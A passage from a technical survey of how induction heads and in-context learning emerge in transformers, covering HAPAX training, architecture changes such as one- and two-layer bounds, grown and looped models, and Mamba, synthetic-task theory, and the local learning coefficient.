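They trained models with a billion weights on the Pile, using Pythia's settings, for 19,900 updates. HAPAX ignored 31.7 percent of tokens, and the stricter version 52.5 percent. The first figure agrees fairly well with the measurements by Aoyama and colleagues. Multiplying frequency by reliability gives the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair, which for 1,024-token passages is about 36 percent in the Pile and only 6 percent in CC100.

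At update 5,000, the ordinary model correctly completed 93.7 percent of repeated random sequences, while the HAPAX model completed 13.3 percent. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5 percent, so the drop came from which tokens HAPAX ignored, not from training on fewer tokens. At the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy was still 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter version's was 89 percent lower.

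Induction heads were rarer and weaker in the HAPAX model. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, and their scores rose suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 0.8, after a gradual rise over 1,800 updates. Prefix matching was also less often accompanied by copying, the other half of the definition of an induction head. Among the ten heads with the highest scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

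Accuracy fell most on tasks that require copying. When asked to pick the first of three listed words, the ordinary model was right 95 percent of the time and the HAPAX model 19 percent. The models did about equally well on 34 tasks that require an answer not copied from the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo", where average accuracy after five examples was 20.6 percent for the ordinary model and 19.5 percent for HAPAX.

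In some of these tasks, the correct answer appears among the examples, so a model can get it right by copying a label. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1 percent and HAPAX's rose to 22.1 percent. Part of this advantage may come from HAPAX's tendency to avoid repeating tokens, which helps whenever the answer is not in the prompt. On a sentiment classification task, HAPAX's accuracy was 17 percent with the ordinary examples and 37 percent when none had the correct label.

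The better evidence comes from tasks whose answers rarely repeat. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, such as giving the past tense of a verb, HAPAX scored about 40 percent and the ordinary model 30 percent, with or without the exclusion. Both models did poorly on translation into English, where HAPAX scored 6.1 percent and the ordinary model 4.3 percent. The HAPAX model still developed function-vector heads and concept heads, which copy whole words rather than single tokens. At least some forms of in-context learning therefore do not require a sharp phase change.

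This also changes how to read the in-context learning score. The score improved abruptly in the ordinary model and got worse over training in the HAPAX model, even though the HAPAX model could learn tasks from examples about as well. When the group computed the score only at positions where copying could not help, the abrupt change disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly, so the jump in ordinary training mostly reflects copying. The same problem affects the study by Chen and colleagues, who added and removed influential sequences and found that the score rose and fell with the induction heads. They took this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but it may show only that the heads support copying.

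The main HAPAX comparison uses one seed per condition. Two more seeds, run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, showed similar trends, as did a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights.

### Induction heads that come back

Before settling on HAPAX, the group tried to suppress induction heads directly by penalizing prefix-matching attention. This lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model still learned to copy by attending one position away from the one the score measures. A model with a low score may therefore still be able to copy. This weakens the conclusion Aoyama and Wilcox drew from their penalized model, which gained less from context but may have copied in some other way. It may also explain the results for the artificial languages in which models copied despite low scores.

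Resetting induction heads increased their number, the opposite of the intended effect. The group gave new random weights to any head in a 160-million-weight model whose induction score passed 0.3, and the model ended up with three times as many heads above 0.25 as an ordinary one. New induction heads replace the lost ones as long as the text makes copying useful. Models have fewer induction heads when they can copy without them. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a separate copying component had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3 on sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

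Some prefix matching survived even in HAPAX. Şahin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads form anyway because they help with other tasks, such as joining the pieces of a word, and that later heads then pick up their output. To test this, they inserted the output of the ordinary model's fifth layer at update 5,000, which includes the output of a previous-token head, into the same model at initialization. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

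The increase is small, but the heads that responded most were among the five strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of ordinary training. Two of HAPAX's three strongest, which started from the same seed, also responded. The random initial weights may therefore favour certain heads, which would help explain why models with different seeds reliably form induction heads, though in different places.

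## Changing the architecture

Copying helps a model predict repetitive text, but the model's architecture determines whether it can copy and which circuit does the copying. Researchers have changed the number of layers, how attention forms its keys, and how a model reaches its full depth. Some have replaced attention altogether.

### One layer and two

The one-layer models in the 2022 survey never formed induction heads, which normally need an earlier layer to mark each token with the one before it. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) worked out how large a one-layer model would have to be to solve the task.

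In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They measure a model's size as the product of its number of heads *h*, its embedding dimension *m* (the length of the vector at each position) and the number of bits *p* it uses for each number. They proved that a one-layer model that solves the task on sequences of *n* tokens must satisfy

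$$hmp\;\ge\;\frac{n-1}{2C}$$

where *C* is a constant. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding dimension are enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. Going from a thousand tokens to a million therefore doubles what two layers need and multiplies the one-layer minimum by a thousand.

The proof uses a puzzle in which Alice has a list of secret bits and Bob wants one of them but can't tell her which. Alice must then send at least as many bits as the list contains. Suppose her bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third. Their inputs together form the sequence 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?, in which Alice's bits fill the even positions and Bob has put a question mark just before the bit he wants. A model that solves the induction task responds to the final question mark with the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is the 1 Bob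 wanted.

In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the sequence. How much each of Alice's tokens contributes depends on that token and the final question mark, but not on where Bob put the earlier question mark. Alice can therefore add up her part of the average in advance and send it as one vector and one number per head, about *hmp* bits. Her message must have at least as many bits as her list, so *hmp* must grow with the length of the sequence. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can change the vector at each of Alice's bits depending on what Bob put before it.

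The theorem doesn't fully explain why the survey's one-layer models failed. They had 12 heads and an embedding dimension of 768, so *hmp* would be about 147,000 even with 16-bit numbers, while their context was 8,192 tokens. They were big enough to satisfy the bound unless the constant is below about 0.03. But a one-layer solution would have to bring a compressed copy of the earlier text to the current position and search it there. The theorem allows any output function for this search, while a real model's output function is much simpler. Training may also fail to find such a solution. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task and two-layer ones were not.

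*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs can implement the basic induction head. The first-layer head needs only relative positions, and the second-layer head needs only the similarity between tokens.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result to induction heads that match the last *k* tokens instead of one. Earlier constructions needed three layers, or a number of heads that grew with *k*. In the new construction, the first head averages the *k* tokens before each position, tripling the weight with each step back. The MLP then computes a similar average that includes the current token, and the second head attends where the two averages agree.

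For example, with *k* = 2 and the sequence A B C A B, the average at C is one quarter B and three quarters A. The MLP's average at the final B is the same, so the similarity between the two averages is 1. If the text had begun B A C, the average at C would have been one quarter A and three quarters B, and the similarity would have been 0.6. The unequal weights preserve the order of the tokens.

These results show what two layers can represent, which may differ from what training produces. The paper's proof about training covers only *k* = 1 and uses a simplified model. In that model, gradient descent first adjusts the first head's position preferences and then the strength of the second head's attention, with the other parts set close to their best values in advance. The paper also describes an experiment in which a two-layer model with one head per layer was trained on random sequences where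 each token depended on the previous three. The model's attention patterns resembled those in the construction.

The Pythia, OLMo and GPT-2 models all have more than two layers, so the minimum depth can't explain the differences in timing among them.

### Mixing neighbouring keys

An induction head needs two layers only because its keys must contain information about the previous token. Olsson and colleagues tested this by supplying that information directly. In their modified models, the key at position *j* for head *h* becomes

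$$\tilde{k}_j^h=\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns during training. When it is 0 in the sequence A B C A B, the key at C is simply B's key, so a query from the final B finds C within a single layer. When it is 0.5, the query matches the earlier B and C equally well, so a head must move toward 0 to perform induction cleanly.

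With mixed keys, the one-layer model went through a phase change and gained the in-context learning that its unmodified control never acquired. The two-layer model went through the phase change earlier than its control. The group writes that in-context learning also formed earlier in larger models, but presents these experiments only for one- and two-layer models.

The one-layer result helps answer the objection that the phase change might be when a model first learns to combine its layers in general. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so induction alone must be able to produce the change. The two-layer result suggests that part of the usual delay before the phase change is the time it takes to form a previous-token head and connect it to a later head. But each design had only one run, so it is unclear how the shift in timing compares with variation between seeds.

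Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as only weak evidence for large models. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but that larger models could also have other mechanisms and that the mechanism could change during training. The gain may also be narrower than it appears, because Şahin and colleagues later found that the jump in the in-context learning score mostly reflects copying.

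### Position embeddings in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 can perform induction without a previous-token head. GPT-2 adds a position embedding, a vector encoding the token's place in the text, to each token's vector in the residual stream. This allows a form of Q-composition in which the first head copies the position embedding of the earlier B, and the induction head shifts it forward by one to find C. Olsson and colleagues call this pointer arithmetic.

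The survey's models could not form this circuit because they do not add position information to the residual stream. In the small models that the group had analysed earlier, every induction head relied on a previous-token head. The architecture therefore limits which circuits can form, even when the behaviour is the same.

Measurements of previous-token heads, such as Trott's scores, would miss this circuit, and removing those heads would not disable it. The distinction may also matter for the timing law of Aoyama and colleagues. They fit it to both GPT-2-style models and Pythia models, which use position information only in the attention calculation. If the two circuits take different amounts of time to form, the fit averages over their formation times.

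Olsson and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-2's heads use pointer arithmetic and did not follow GPT-2 through training. They show that a second circuit exists, but not whether every seed of the same model would form it.

### Growing and looping

A standard transformer has all its layers from the start of training. A grown model starts with a few layers and copies some of them at intervals, and the copies then train independently. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times to each token, with the same weights each time. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) compared these two designs with ordinary training.

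Their largest comparison uses a standard model with 3 billion weights and 36 layers. The grown model starts with 4 layers and adds 4 at a time, always by copying the middle four, until it also has 36. With eight layers numbered 0 to 7, a copy produces the order

$$0,1,2,3,4,5,\;2,3,4,5,\;6,7$$

Each copy keeps the weights and the optimizer's running averages from the original. The looped model has 10 ordinary layers, then a block of 8 that it applies twice, then another 10. It also applies 36 layers to each token, but has only 28 sets of weights and about 2.45 billion weights in total. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

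The group measured prefix matching as the average score of the highest-scoring 2 percent of heads, which is 12 heads at full depth. The table gives the results.

| | Standard | Grown | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers at the start of training | 36 | 4 | 28, with 8 of them applied twice |
| Final score of the best 12 heads | Reference | Higher | About the same |
| Where the best heads are | No repeating pattern | Same head number, at multiples of four layers apart | Same heads in both passes through the block |

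Adding layers early in training lowered the grown model's prefix-matching scores, but they recovered quickly. Its final 12 strong heads can be traced back through the copies to only four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of those four, both in the third layer, already had high scores before the first copy, and ten of the final 12 heads descend from them. The other two final heads descend from heads that started with low scores and became induction heads later.

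Growing the model from 4 to 36 layers gives each original head nine versions, counting itself, so the two early induction heads have 18 between them. Ten of these 18 are among the 12 strongest heads at the end. One of the two early heads still has a high score at the end but has dropped out of the top 12, while three of its copies are in it.

At least within one run, this makes the location of induction heads far more predictable than in the three models that Xu examined. A researcher who knows a grown model's early induction heads and its copying schedule knows where to look for most of the strong ones later. But another seed could start with different early heads, and the copying would spread those instead.

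The study doesn't show whether growing or looping changes when induction heads first form. The first copy comes after about 2,760 updates, or 6.5 billion tokens, in the published schedule. The timing law predicts that the heads form after about 315 updates at this batch size and context length, although the learning rate was still rising then and may have delayed them. The measurements start at update 2,000, and Kapl and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are too far apart to show the earliest transition. They also trained only one seed of each language model, so some of the difference in the final scores could be chance.

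A smaller image task with eight seeds per design gives better evidence on timing. Each sequence shows eight labeled handwritten characters, and the model must predict the label of a ninth. The labels change between sequences, so the model has to use the examples. A standard 12-layer model learned the task later than three others: a standard 4-layer model, a looped model that applies four layers three times, and a model grown from 4 to 12 layers. All four reached almost 100 percent accuracy within a million updates.

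Much of the grown model's advantage may come from starting small. It is the same run as the 4-layer model for the first 50,000 updates, until the first copy. The looped model also has only four sets of layer weights, which suggests that the number of separate layers matters more here than the number of steps of computation. The result is the opposite of that in the retrained Pythia models, where the larger model formed its strongest induction head earlier, so greater depth may not have the same effect on every task.

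When the labels stayed fixed, models could also memorize them, and their ability to use the examples rose early and then faded. The grown and looped models kept more of this ability than the standard 12-layer model and memorized less.

The group also replaced the outputs of the strongest induction heads in the finished language models with their average values. When it replaced larger fractions of heads, performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, both on tasks with examples in the prompt and on later tokens in ordinary text. In all three models, function-vector heads were still more important than induction heads for the tasks with examples.

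The in-context learning score weakened over training in all three models because they improved more on early tokens than on later ones. In the 2022 survey, the score had stayed constant. The grown and looped models finished with stronger scores than the standard model, but they predicted early tokens worse, which leaves more room for improvement from context. The looped model's loss was still higher than the standard model's at the end of the 4,096-token context. The grown model caught up with the standard model at around the 1,000th token and did better after that, so its stronger score reflects better prediction later in the text.

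### Models without attention

A mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE changes the MLPs but keeps attention, so it can form the usual induction circuit. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size state that they update at each token, so they cannot look back at earlier tokens and must rely on what the state has stored.

*Mamba* (2023), which introduced the design, includes a small induction task. The researchers trained two-layer models with a vocabulary of 16 tokens on sequences of 256 tokens, then tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. This measures how far a learned rule extends to longer sequences, not when in training a model learns it. The task also requires little memory because its vocabulary is thousands of times smaller than that of natural text. A model only needs to remember which token last followed each of the 16, which takes 64 bits however long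 the sequence is.

*Towards Universality* (2024) found that Mamba language models perform induction by a mechanism similar to the one in transformers, with slight differences. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared Mamba's internal states at matching positions in repeated sequences. The states were very similar, and the paper concludes that Mamba recognizes repeated patterns but needs a longer context than a transformer before induction appears. This difference is in how much text the trained model must read, not in how long it must train. Similar states are weaker evidence of induction than copying would be, because the same recent tokens can produce similar states in a model that never uses the repetition.

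Michaelov and colleagues followed Mamba and RWKV through training, but they measured word statistics, not induction. These studies therefore do not show whether models without attention have their own phase change, or whether it would come at the same point in training.

Researchers could compare Mamba with a transformer trained on the same text, with the same batch size and context length, by measuring each model's recall accuracy on repeated random tokens and its in-context learning score. Both measures need only the model's predictions, whereas the prefix-matching score needs attention weights, which Mamba doesn't have.

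## Small synthetic tasks and the theory built on them

Nobody knows how low a model's loss on ordinary text could go, so when the loss levels off it is hard to say what the model still lacks. Researchers have therefore also trained small transformers on artificial tasks whose best possible answer they can calculate. At any point in training, they can compare the model's predictions with those of a known rule, and they can change one property of the data while holding the rest fixed. The models also train quickly. The runs in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* took about seven minutes each on a 2018 laptop, so the group could repeat them with different random seeds, which is rarely done for language models.

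### From single tokens to pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the previous token. Most of their chains have only two or three tokens. Each training sequence comes from a new chain with randomly drawn probabilities, so the model has to estimate those probabilities from the sequence rather than memorize them.

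Suppose the model has read A B A A B A and must give the probability that B comes next. Three rules each give a different answer.

| Rule | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Two possible tokens, treated as equally likely | 1/2 |
| Single-token counts | 2 of the 6 tokens are B | 1/3 |
| Pair counts | B followed 2 of the 3 earlier As | 2/3 |

The last rule is the right one for a Markov chain, with a small correction. Three observations are weak evidence about a chain, so the best estimate of the probability that token *j* follows token *i* adds one to every count:

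$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is how many times *j* has followed *i*, *N*ᵢ is how many times anything has followed *i*, and *k* is the number of different tokens. In the example this gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 3/5. The correction matters less as the sequence grows.

A transformer can carry out the pair rule with a variant of the induction head. At the final A, the head spreads its attention over every token that followed an earlier A (B, A and B in the example) and so computes their proportions. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. By the end of training, their models attended this way, with a first layer that attended to the previous token. One-layer models never learned the pair rule.

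The models went through the three rules in the order of the table. At first their predictions were close to uniform. The loss then fell quickly to the level that single-token counts can reach and stayed near it for a long time, before a second sudden drop brought it close to the best possible value. When each token depended on the previous two, the models went through a fourth stage for the longer pattern. Michaelov and colleagues found a similar order in language models, where word frequency came before longer word sequences, but those statistics came from the training corpus rather than the context.

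To test whether single-token counts help models learn pair counts or get in the way and prolong the plateau, the group trained models on chains where single-token counts carry no information. With two tokens, this happens when A and B are equally likely to repeat themselves, since each then makes up half of the sequence in the long run. Models trained on these chains learned the pair rule much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original mixture of chains. The simpler rule therefore seems to delay the better one, but the group claims only that it may, because the pair probabilities of the altered chains may also differ in how easy they are to learn.

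The group also worked out why a model would stop at the simpler rule. They replaced the transformer with a minimal model that has one weight for each distance the first layer can look back and one small matrix for how the second layer matches tokens, then calculated the first two updates for chains with two tokens. The first update moves the second layer in the right direction, because the weight that matches a token with itself grows about four times as much as the weight that matches it with the other token. This update does not help the first layer, which mostly learns to look at the current token. The weight on the previous token becomes the largest only at the second update, when the second layer is partly trained. A model whose second layer is still nearly uniform and whose first layer looks at the current token computes the single-token rule.

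This explains the order of learning better than the length of the plateau, because the minimal model spends much less time at the single-token rule than a transformer does, if it stops there at all. The model always starts from the same constant weights, so it can't show how much timing varies between seeds. The calculation also predicted that, on the way to the solution, the first layer comes to favour looking back any odd number of tokens, though only looking back by one is useful. The group saw this pattern in transformers shortly before the second drop in loss.

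### Three parts that must form together

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* uses a task with images of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters, each followed by a label, then shows one of the characters again, and the model has to give its label. There are 50 characters and five labels. The researchers assign the labels at random in every sequence, so the model can only find the answer in the context. The models have two attention-only layers with eight heads each.

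The loss first levelled off when the model was right half the time. Guessing among all five labels would give 20 percent accuracy, so the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, but not how to tell which was correct. This resembles the single-token stage in the Markov chains. Then the loss fell abruptly, induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. The models also did well on characters and pairs of labels not seen in training.

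To find out which parts of the circuit slowed the models' learning, the group developed a method called clamping. They supply the correct result of one step throughout training and let the model learn the rest. Ablation instead identifies the parts that a trained model uses. The table shows the results of clamping different steps.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
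| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Almost the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying the label to the output | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
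| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The group concluded that the circuit has three parts: the previous-token step in the first layer, matching the current token to the right earlier position, and copying the label found there. A model learns each part fairly smoothly when it already has the other two, and the abrupt change comes from learning all three together.

A toy version with three numbers shows why. Suppose a model must make the product *abc* equal 1, and its loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². The slope that moves *a* toward the solution is *bc*(1 − *abc*). If all three numbers start at 0.1, this slope is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already 1 and *a* is still 0.1, it is 0.9, about ninety times as large. Each number therefore hardly changes until the others have grown, and then growth in each one speeds up the others. The group argues that the plateau should get longer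 as the number of parts increases.

The three parts also explain how the data affect timing. Adding characters delayed the induction heads by slowing only the learning of matching, while adding labels delayed them by slowing only the learning of copying. The group suggests that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. Aoyama and colleagues also expect vocabulary size to affect timing, but their timing law for natural text doesn't include it, and the GPT-2 models they trained on natural text all had the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

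The group repeated its analysis with five initialization seeds, and the three parts appeared in all of them. The effect of the number of labels held for most seeds, although sometimes a model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Changing only the order of the training data made little or no difference. This comparison isn't possible with the PolyPythias, because their seeds change the initial weights and the batches together.

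The initial weights also affected how the two layers connected. The group trained a new second layer on top of a finished first layer, and the second layer learned much faster when both came from the same seed than when they came from different seeds. A first layer can write its information into the residual stream in many ways, and the initial weights determine which one it uses. Two models can therefore have the same kind of circuit without their layers being interchangeable.

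Within a single run, all eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. The strongest head reached 98 percent accuracy on its own, and so did the other seven together. The group then trained models with only one working second-layer head. Each of the eight heads learned the task, but later than the full model did. The head that learned fastest on its own was also the strongest in the full model. Across the five seeds, heads that learned faster alone tended to be stronger in the full model, though the relationship was loose. This supports the suggestion by Şahin and colleagues that random initial weights give some heads an advantage.

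### Using the context or memorizing

In both of these tasks, only the context contains the answer. Real text also rewards in-weights learning, such as memorizing that "Turing" often follows "Alan". In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained models on sequences of images and labels that allowed both kinds of learning. The models used the context more and memorized less when classes appeared in bursts, when the images in a class varied, and when class membership changed. Only giving the labels a Zipfian distribution produced strong learning of both kinds.

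Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning in an In-Context Classification Task*, found similar effects in a smaller attention-only network. Burstier sequences and more classes favoured in-context learning, and Zipfian frequencies let a model learn both in context and in its weights. In-context learning appeared abruptly when an induction head formed. Reddy also reproduced the influence of the data in a simplified, three-parameter model of the head.

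Reddy followed the head's formation with progress measures, which are quantities tracked during ordinary training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* shows a limit of this method. In an ordinary run, a progress measure for copying rises abruptly, as does the measure for the rest of the circuit. When the other parts are clamped, copying improves smoothly, so its abrupt rise in the ordinary run comes from the parts it depends on.

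The number of classes seems to have opposite effects in the two tasks. In Reddy's, more classes favour in-context learning, while in the clamping study, more characters delay induction heads. The difference probably comes from whether memorizing is possible. More classes make matching harder in both tasks, but in Reddy's they also make it harder to memorize, which is the alternative to in-context learning.

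In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) calculated how much memorizing hinders the formation of induction heads. They analysed a transformer with two layers and one head per layer that completes token pairs. Under several simplifying assumptions, they proved that if the weights start within a certain 28-dimensional space, training keeps them there. They did not prove that weights starting elsewhere move toward this space, though the weights did so in their experiments.

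Four of the 28 directions account for most of the learning. Three make up the induction circuit: attending to the previous token, matching, and reading out the answer. These are close to the three parts found by clamping, although the task is different. The fourth is a memorized table of which token goes with which. When the group restricted training to these four directions, both abilities emerged much as in unrestricted training.

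The memorized table forms first. Wherever it already gives the right answer, the loss is close to zero and the induction circuit gets almost no gradient. Let *f*ᵣ be the share of tokens that are too rare to memorize, and *f*ᵥ the share of the remaining cases in which the context gives a common token a different partner from its usual one. The induction circuit's gradient is then multiplied by approximately

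$$f_r+(1-f_r)\,f_v$$

If 10 percent of tokens are rare and 20 percent of common tokens have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. With neither, the factor is zero and an induction head gives the model no benefit. As with single-token counts in the Markov chains, a solution that is easier to learn removes much of the benefit of learning the better one.

A gradient 28 percent as strong doesn't necessarily mean that induction heads take three or four times as long to form. Language models usually train with optimizers that rescale the gradient of each weight, which would offset part of the difference. The formula also assumes that the memorized table is already strong, but in real training the table strengthens gradually. The formula is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for exactly when induction heads form.

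Musat and colleagues prove a second theorem, on burstiness. Suppose the relevant pair appears *b* times among *n* pairs in the context. When *n* is much larger than *b*, the gradient for the induction circuit is proportional to *b*. The proof also shows that the gradient is of order *b*/*n*, so adding irrelevant pairs weakens it.

### Why longer contexts seem to have opposite effects

Other artificial tasks also show that irrelevant context slows learning. In *The Emergence of Sparse Attention*, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) studied when transformers learn to attend mainly to a few relevant tokens, as an induction head does. On a recall task, where the model must find the partner of an item seen earlier, transformers learned this later when the context was longer and sooner when the data were bursty. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Musat and colleagues (2025),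 a group that overlaps with Zucchet's, derived that the time an induction head takes to form in a simplified two-layer transformer grows with the square of the context length.

A rough argument could explain the square. An untrained head spreads its attention about evenly, so the right token gets about a tenth of it among 10 tokens and a thousandth among 1,000, and the signal that would teach the head to attend to that token is correspondingly weak. An induction circuit needs two heads to find the right token. If each head's signal is inversely proportional to the context length, the product of the two signals is inversely proportional to its square.

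Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite in natural text, where models with longer contexts formed induction heads after fewer updates. Under their timing law, doubling the context length multiplies the number of updates by 0.65, while a quadratic law would multiply it by 4. Part of this conflict comes from measuring time in updates. When time is measured in tokens, longer contexts delay induction heads in natural text as well.

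To explain the rest of the conflict, Aoyama and colleagues propose that a longer context has three effects. It gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update, it contains more repeated pairs, and it makes the right earlier token harder to find, because that token is further away and there are more candidates. They think the first two effects dominate in ordinary text, while the recall task isolates the third. The apparent reversal in their own runs with the longest contexts fits this idea.

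A theory like that of Musat and colleagues can't explain the benefit of more tokens per update, because it uses the expected gradient, the average over all possible training sequences. More tokens help by making a batch's estimate of this average less noisy, and the theory already uses the exact average.

Longer contexts probably have some advantage beyond supplying more tokens per update. If the context length doubles and the batch size halves, the number of tokens per update stays the same, but the timing law predicts only 84 percent as many updates. This figure is uncertain because the two exponents come from different series of runs.

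Extra repetition is an obvious possible explanation. Aoyama and colleagues found that repetition in natural text becomes more frequent and more reliable as the passage gets longer. The ratio *b*/*n* in the second theorem suggests why this could matter. In a recall task, a longer context adds irrelevant pairs but no relevant ones, so the ratio falls. In natural text, both numbers grow, so the signal need not weaken if useful repeats grow at least as fast as the text.

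One difficulty with this account is that varying repetition on its own had no significant effect on when induction heads started to form in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, though their few runs could have missed a moderate effect. They therefore attributed the earlier start in longer contexts to tokens per update alone, but their discussion of the conflict also gives repetition a role.

### A threshold in the amount of data

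The theories above follow a model from one update to the next. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, instead calculate which attention pattern is most probable after a model has fully learned from a given number of training sequences. They study a single attention layer whose task is to output the previous token at every position. This is the job of a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. They call it a copy head, whereas the clamping study uses "copying" for the last step.

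Their method is Bayesian. They begin with a probability distribution over the weights before training, called the prior, and calculate how the training data change it. Because every position has the same task, they can describe the attention pattern *G* with two numbers:

$$G=u\,U+s\,S$$

Here *U* is the pattern that attends equally to every token, and *S* is the pattern that attends only to the previous token, both scaled to the same overall size. The number *u* measures how much the head averages over the whole context, and *s* measures how much it attends to the previous token. Averaging over the context gives single-token counts, so *U* corresponds to the intermediate stage in the Markov chains.

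The type of attention determines how sudden the change is. With softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one, the model kept averaging over the context until it had about 300 training sequences. The loss then dropped suddenly as the model switched to using the previous token. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the model began averaging with fewer than 100 sequences, and the previous-token pattern grew gradually between about 300 and 800. Lavie and colleagues confirmed the transitions by sampling from the distribution and by training networks with the Adam optimizer.

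Earlier work on a simplified linear transformer found two stages of induction head formation, one with a duration proportional to the context length and the other with a duration proportional to its square. Lavie and colleagues match these to their own two stages. They also point out that how duration grows with context length doesn't show whether a transition is sudden or gradual, because both kinds can follow the same growth rate. If the softmax makes the change abrupt, models with linear attention should form previous-token heads more gradually.

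The threshold of 300 sequences is the same for every seed because it depends only on the task, the architecture and the typical size of the initial weights. The theory describes which pattern is better for a given amount of data, but a training run may not reach that pattern at once. Near the threshold, the averaging pattern and the previous-token pattern are both stable solutions, so a run can stay in the averaging pattern after the previous-token pattern has become better. This delay could well vary between seeds, and the theory does not predict it.

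The calculation also assumes that the model trains for as long as necessary on a fixed set of sequences. A language model usually sees each text only once, so the amount of data and the number of updates increase together. The figure of 300 sequences therefore doesn't directly predict how many updates or tokens it takes for induction heads to form in Pythia or GPT-2.

### Which pair of heads wins

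The theorems of Musat and colleagues predict how strongly the data push a model toward an induction circuit, but not when the circuit will form or from which heads. To study which heads form the circuit, the group trained three-layer transformers with one head per layer on the same pair-completion task. Such a model can build the circuit from any two of its three heads.

They varied two initial weights, one controlling matching in the circuit formed by the first and second heads, and the other in the circuit formed by the second and third. Each of the three circuits won for some combination of starting values. The boundaries between the second-third circuit and the other two were sharp, so a small change in the starting weights could decide the winner. The change was more gradual between the other two circuits, which share the same previous-token head.

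The second-third circuit won when its initial weights were the largest, but the first-second circuit won only when its own weight and that of the competing second-third circuit both started large. Musat and colleagues suggest that a strong start for the second-third circuit holds back the first-third circuit, which would otherwise win, and so lets the first-second circuit win. Training curves from 12 seeds appear to fit this explanation.

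Even with three possible circuits, the initial weights affect the outcome, and their size alone doesn't predict how. The largest model that Aoyama and colleagues trained has 24 layers of 16 heads, which gives 70,656 pairs of heads in different layers. Many of those pairs could share the work, as the eight heads did in the image task, and no current theory predicts from the initial weights which pairs will.

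## Tracking stages with the local learning coefficient

The studies above looked for induction heads with purpose-built scores, which can't reveal a stage that nobody expected. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead estimated a general property of the weights, the local learning coefficient (LLC), throughout training. They divided the run wherever the LLC curve levelled off, and only then checked what the model had learned in each stage. In a small language model, previous-token heads and induction heads formed in the third and fourth stages. All five runs with different seeds went through the same first four stages.

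### The volume of nearby low-loss weights

At a local minimum *w*\* of the loss, no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Some small changes raise it, and others leave it the same, for instance because the model does not use a weight or because two changes cancel out. The more small changes leave the loss the same, the more degenerate the minimum.

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with this kind of freedom. It starts from the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum:

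$$V(\varepsilon)=\text{vol}\{w \text{ near } w^*:\ \ell(w)\le \ell(w^*)+\varepsilon\}\;\approx\; c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constants *c* and *m* also depend on the minimum. In simple cases *m* is 1, so the logarithm drops out.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*². The weights with a loss of at most ε run from −0.1 to 0.1 when ε is 0.01, and from −0.01 to 0.01 when ε is 0.0001. Dividing ε by 100 divides the interval's length by 10, so the length is proportional to the square root of ε and the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, dividing the length by 10 requires dividing ε by 10,000, and the LLC is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC.

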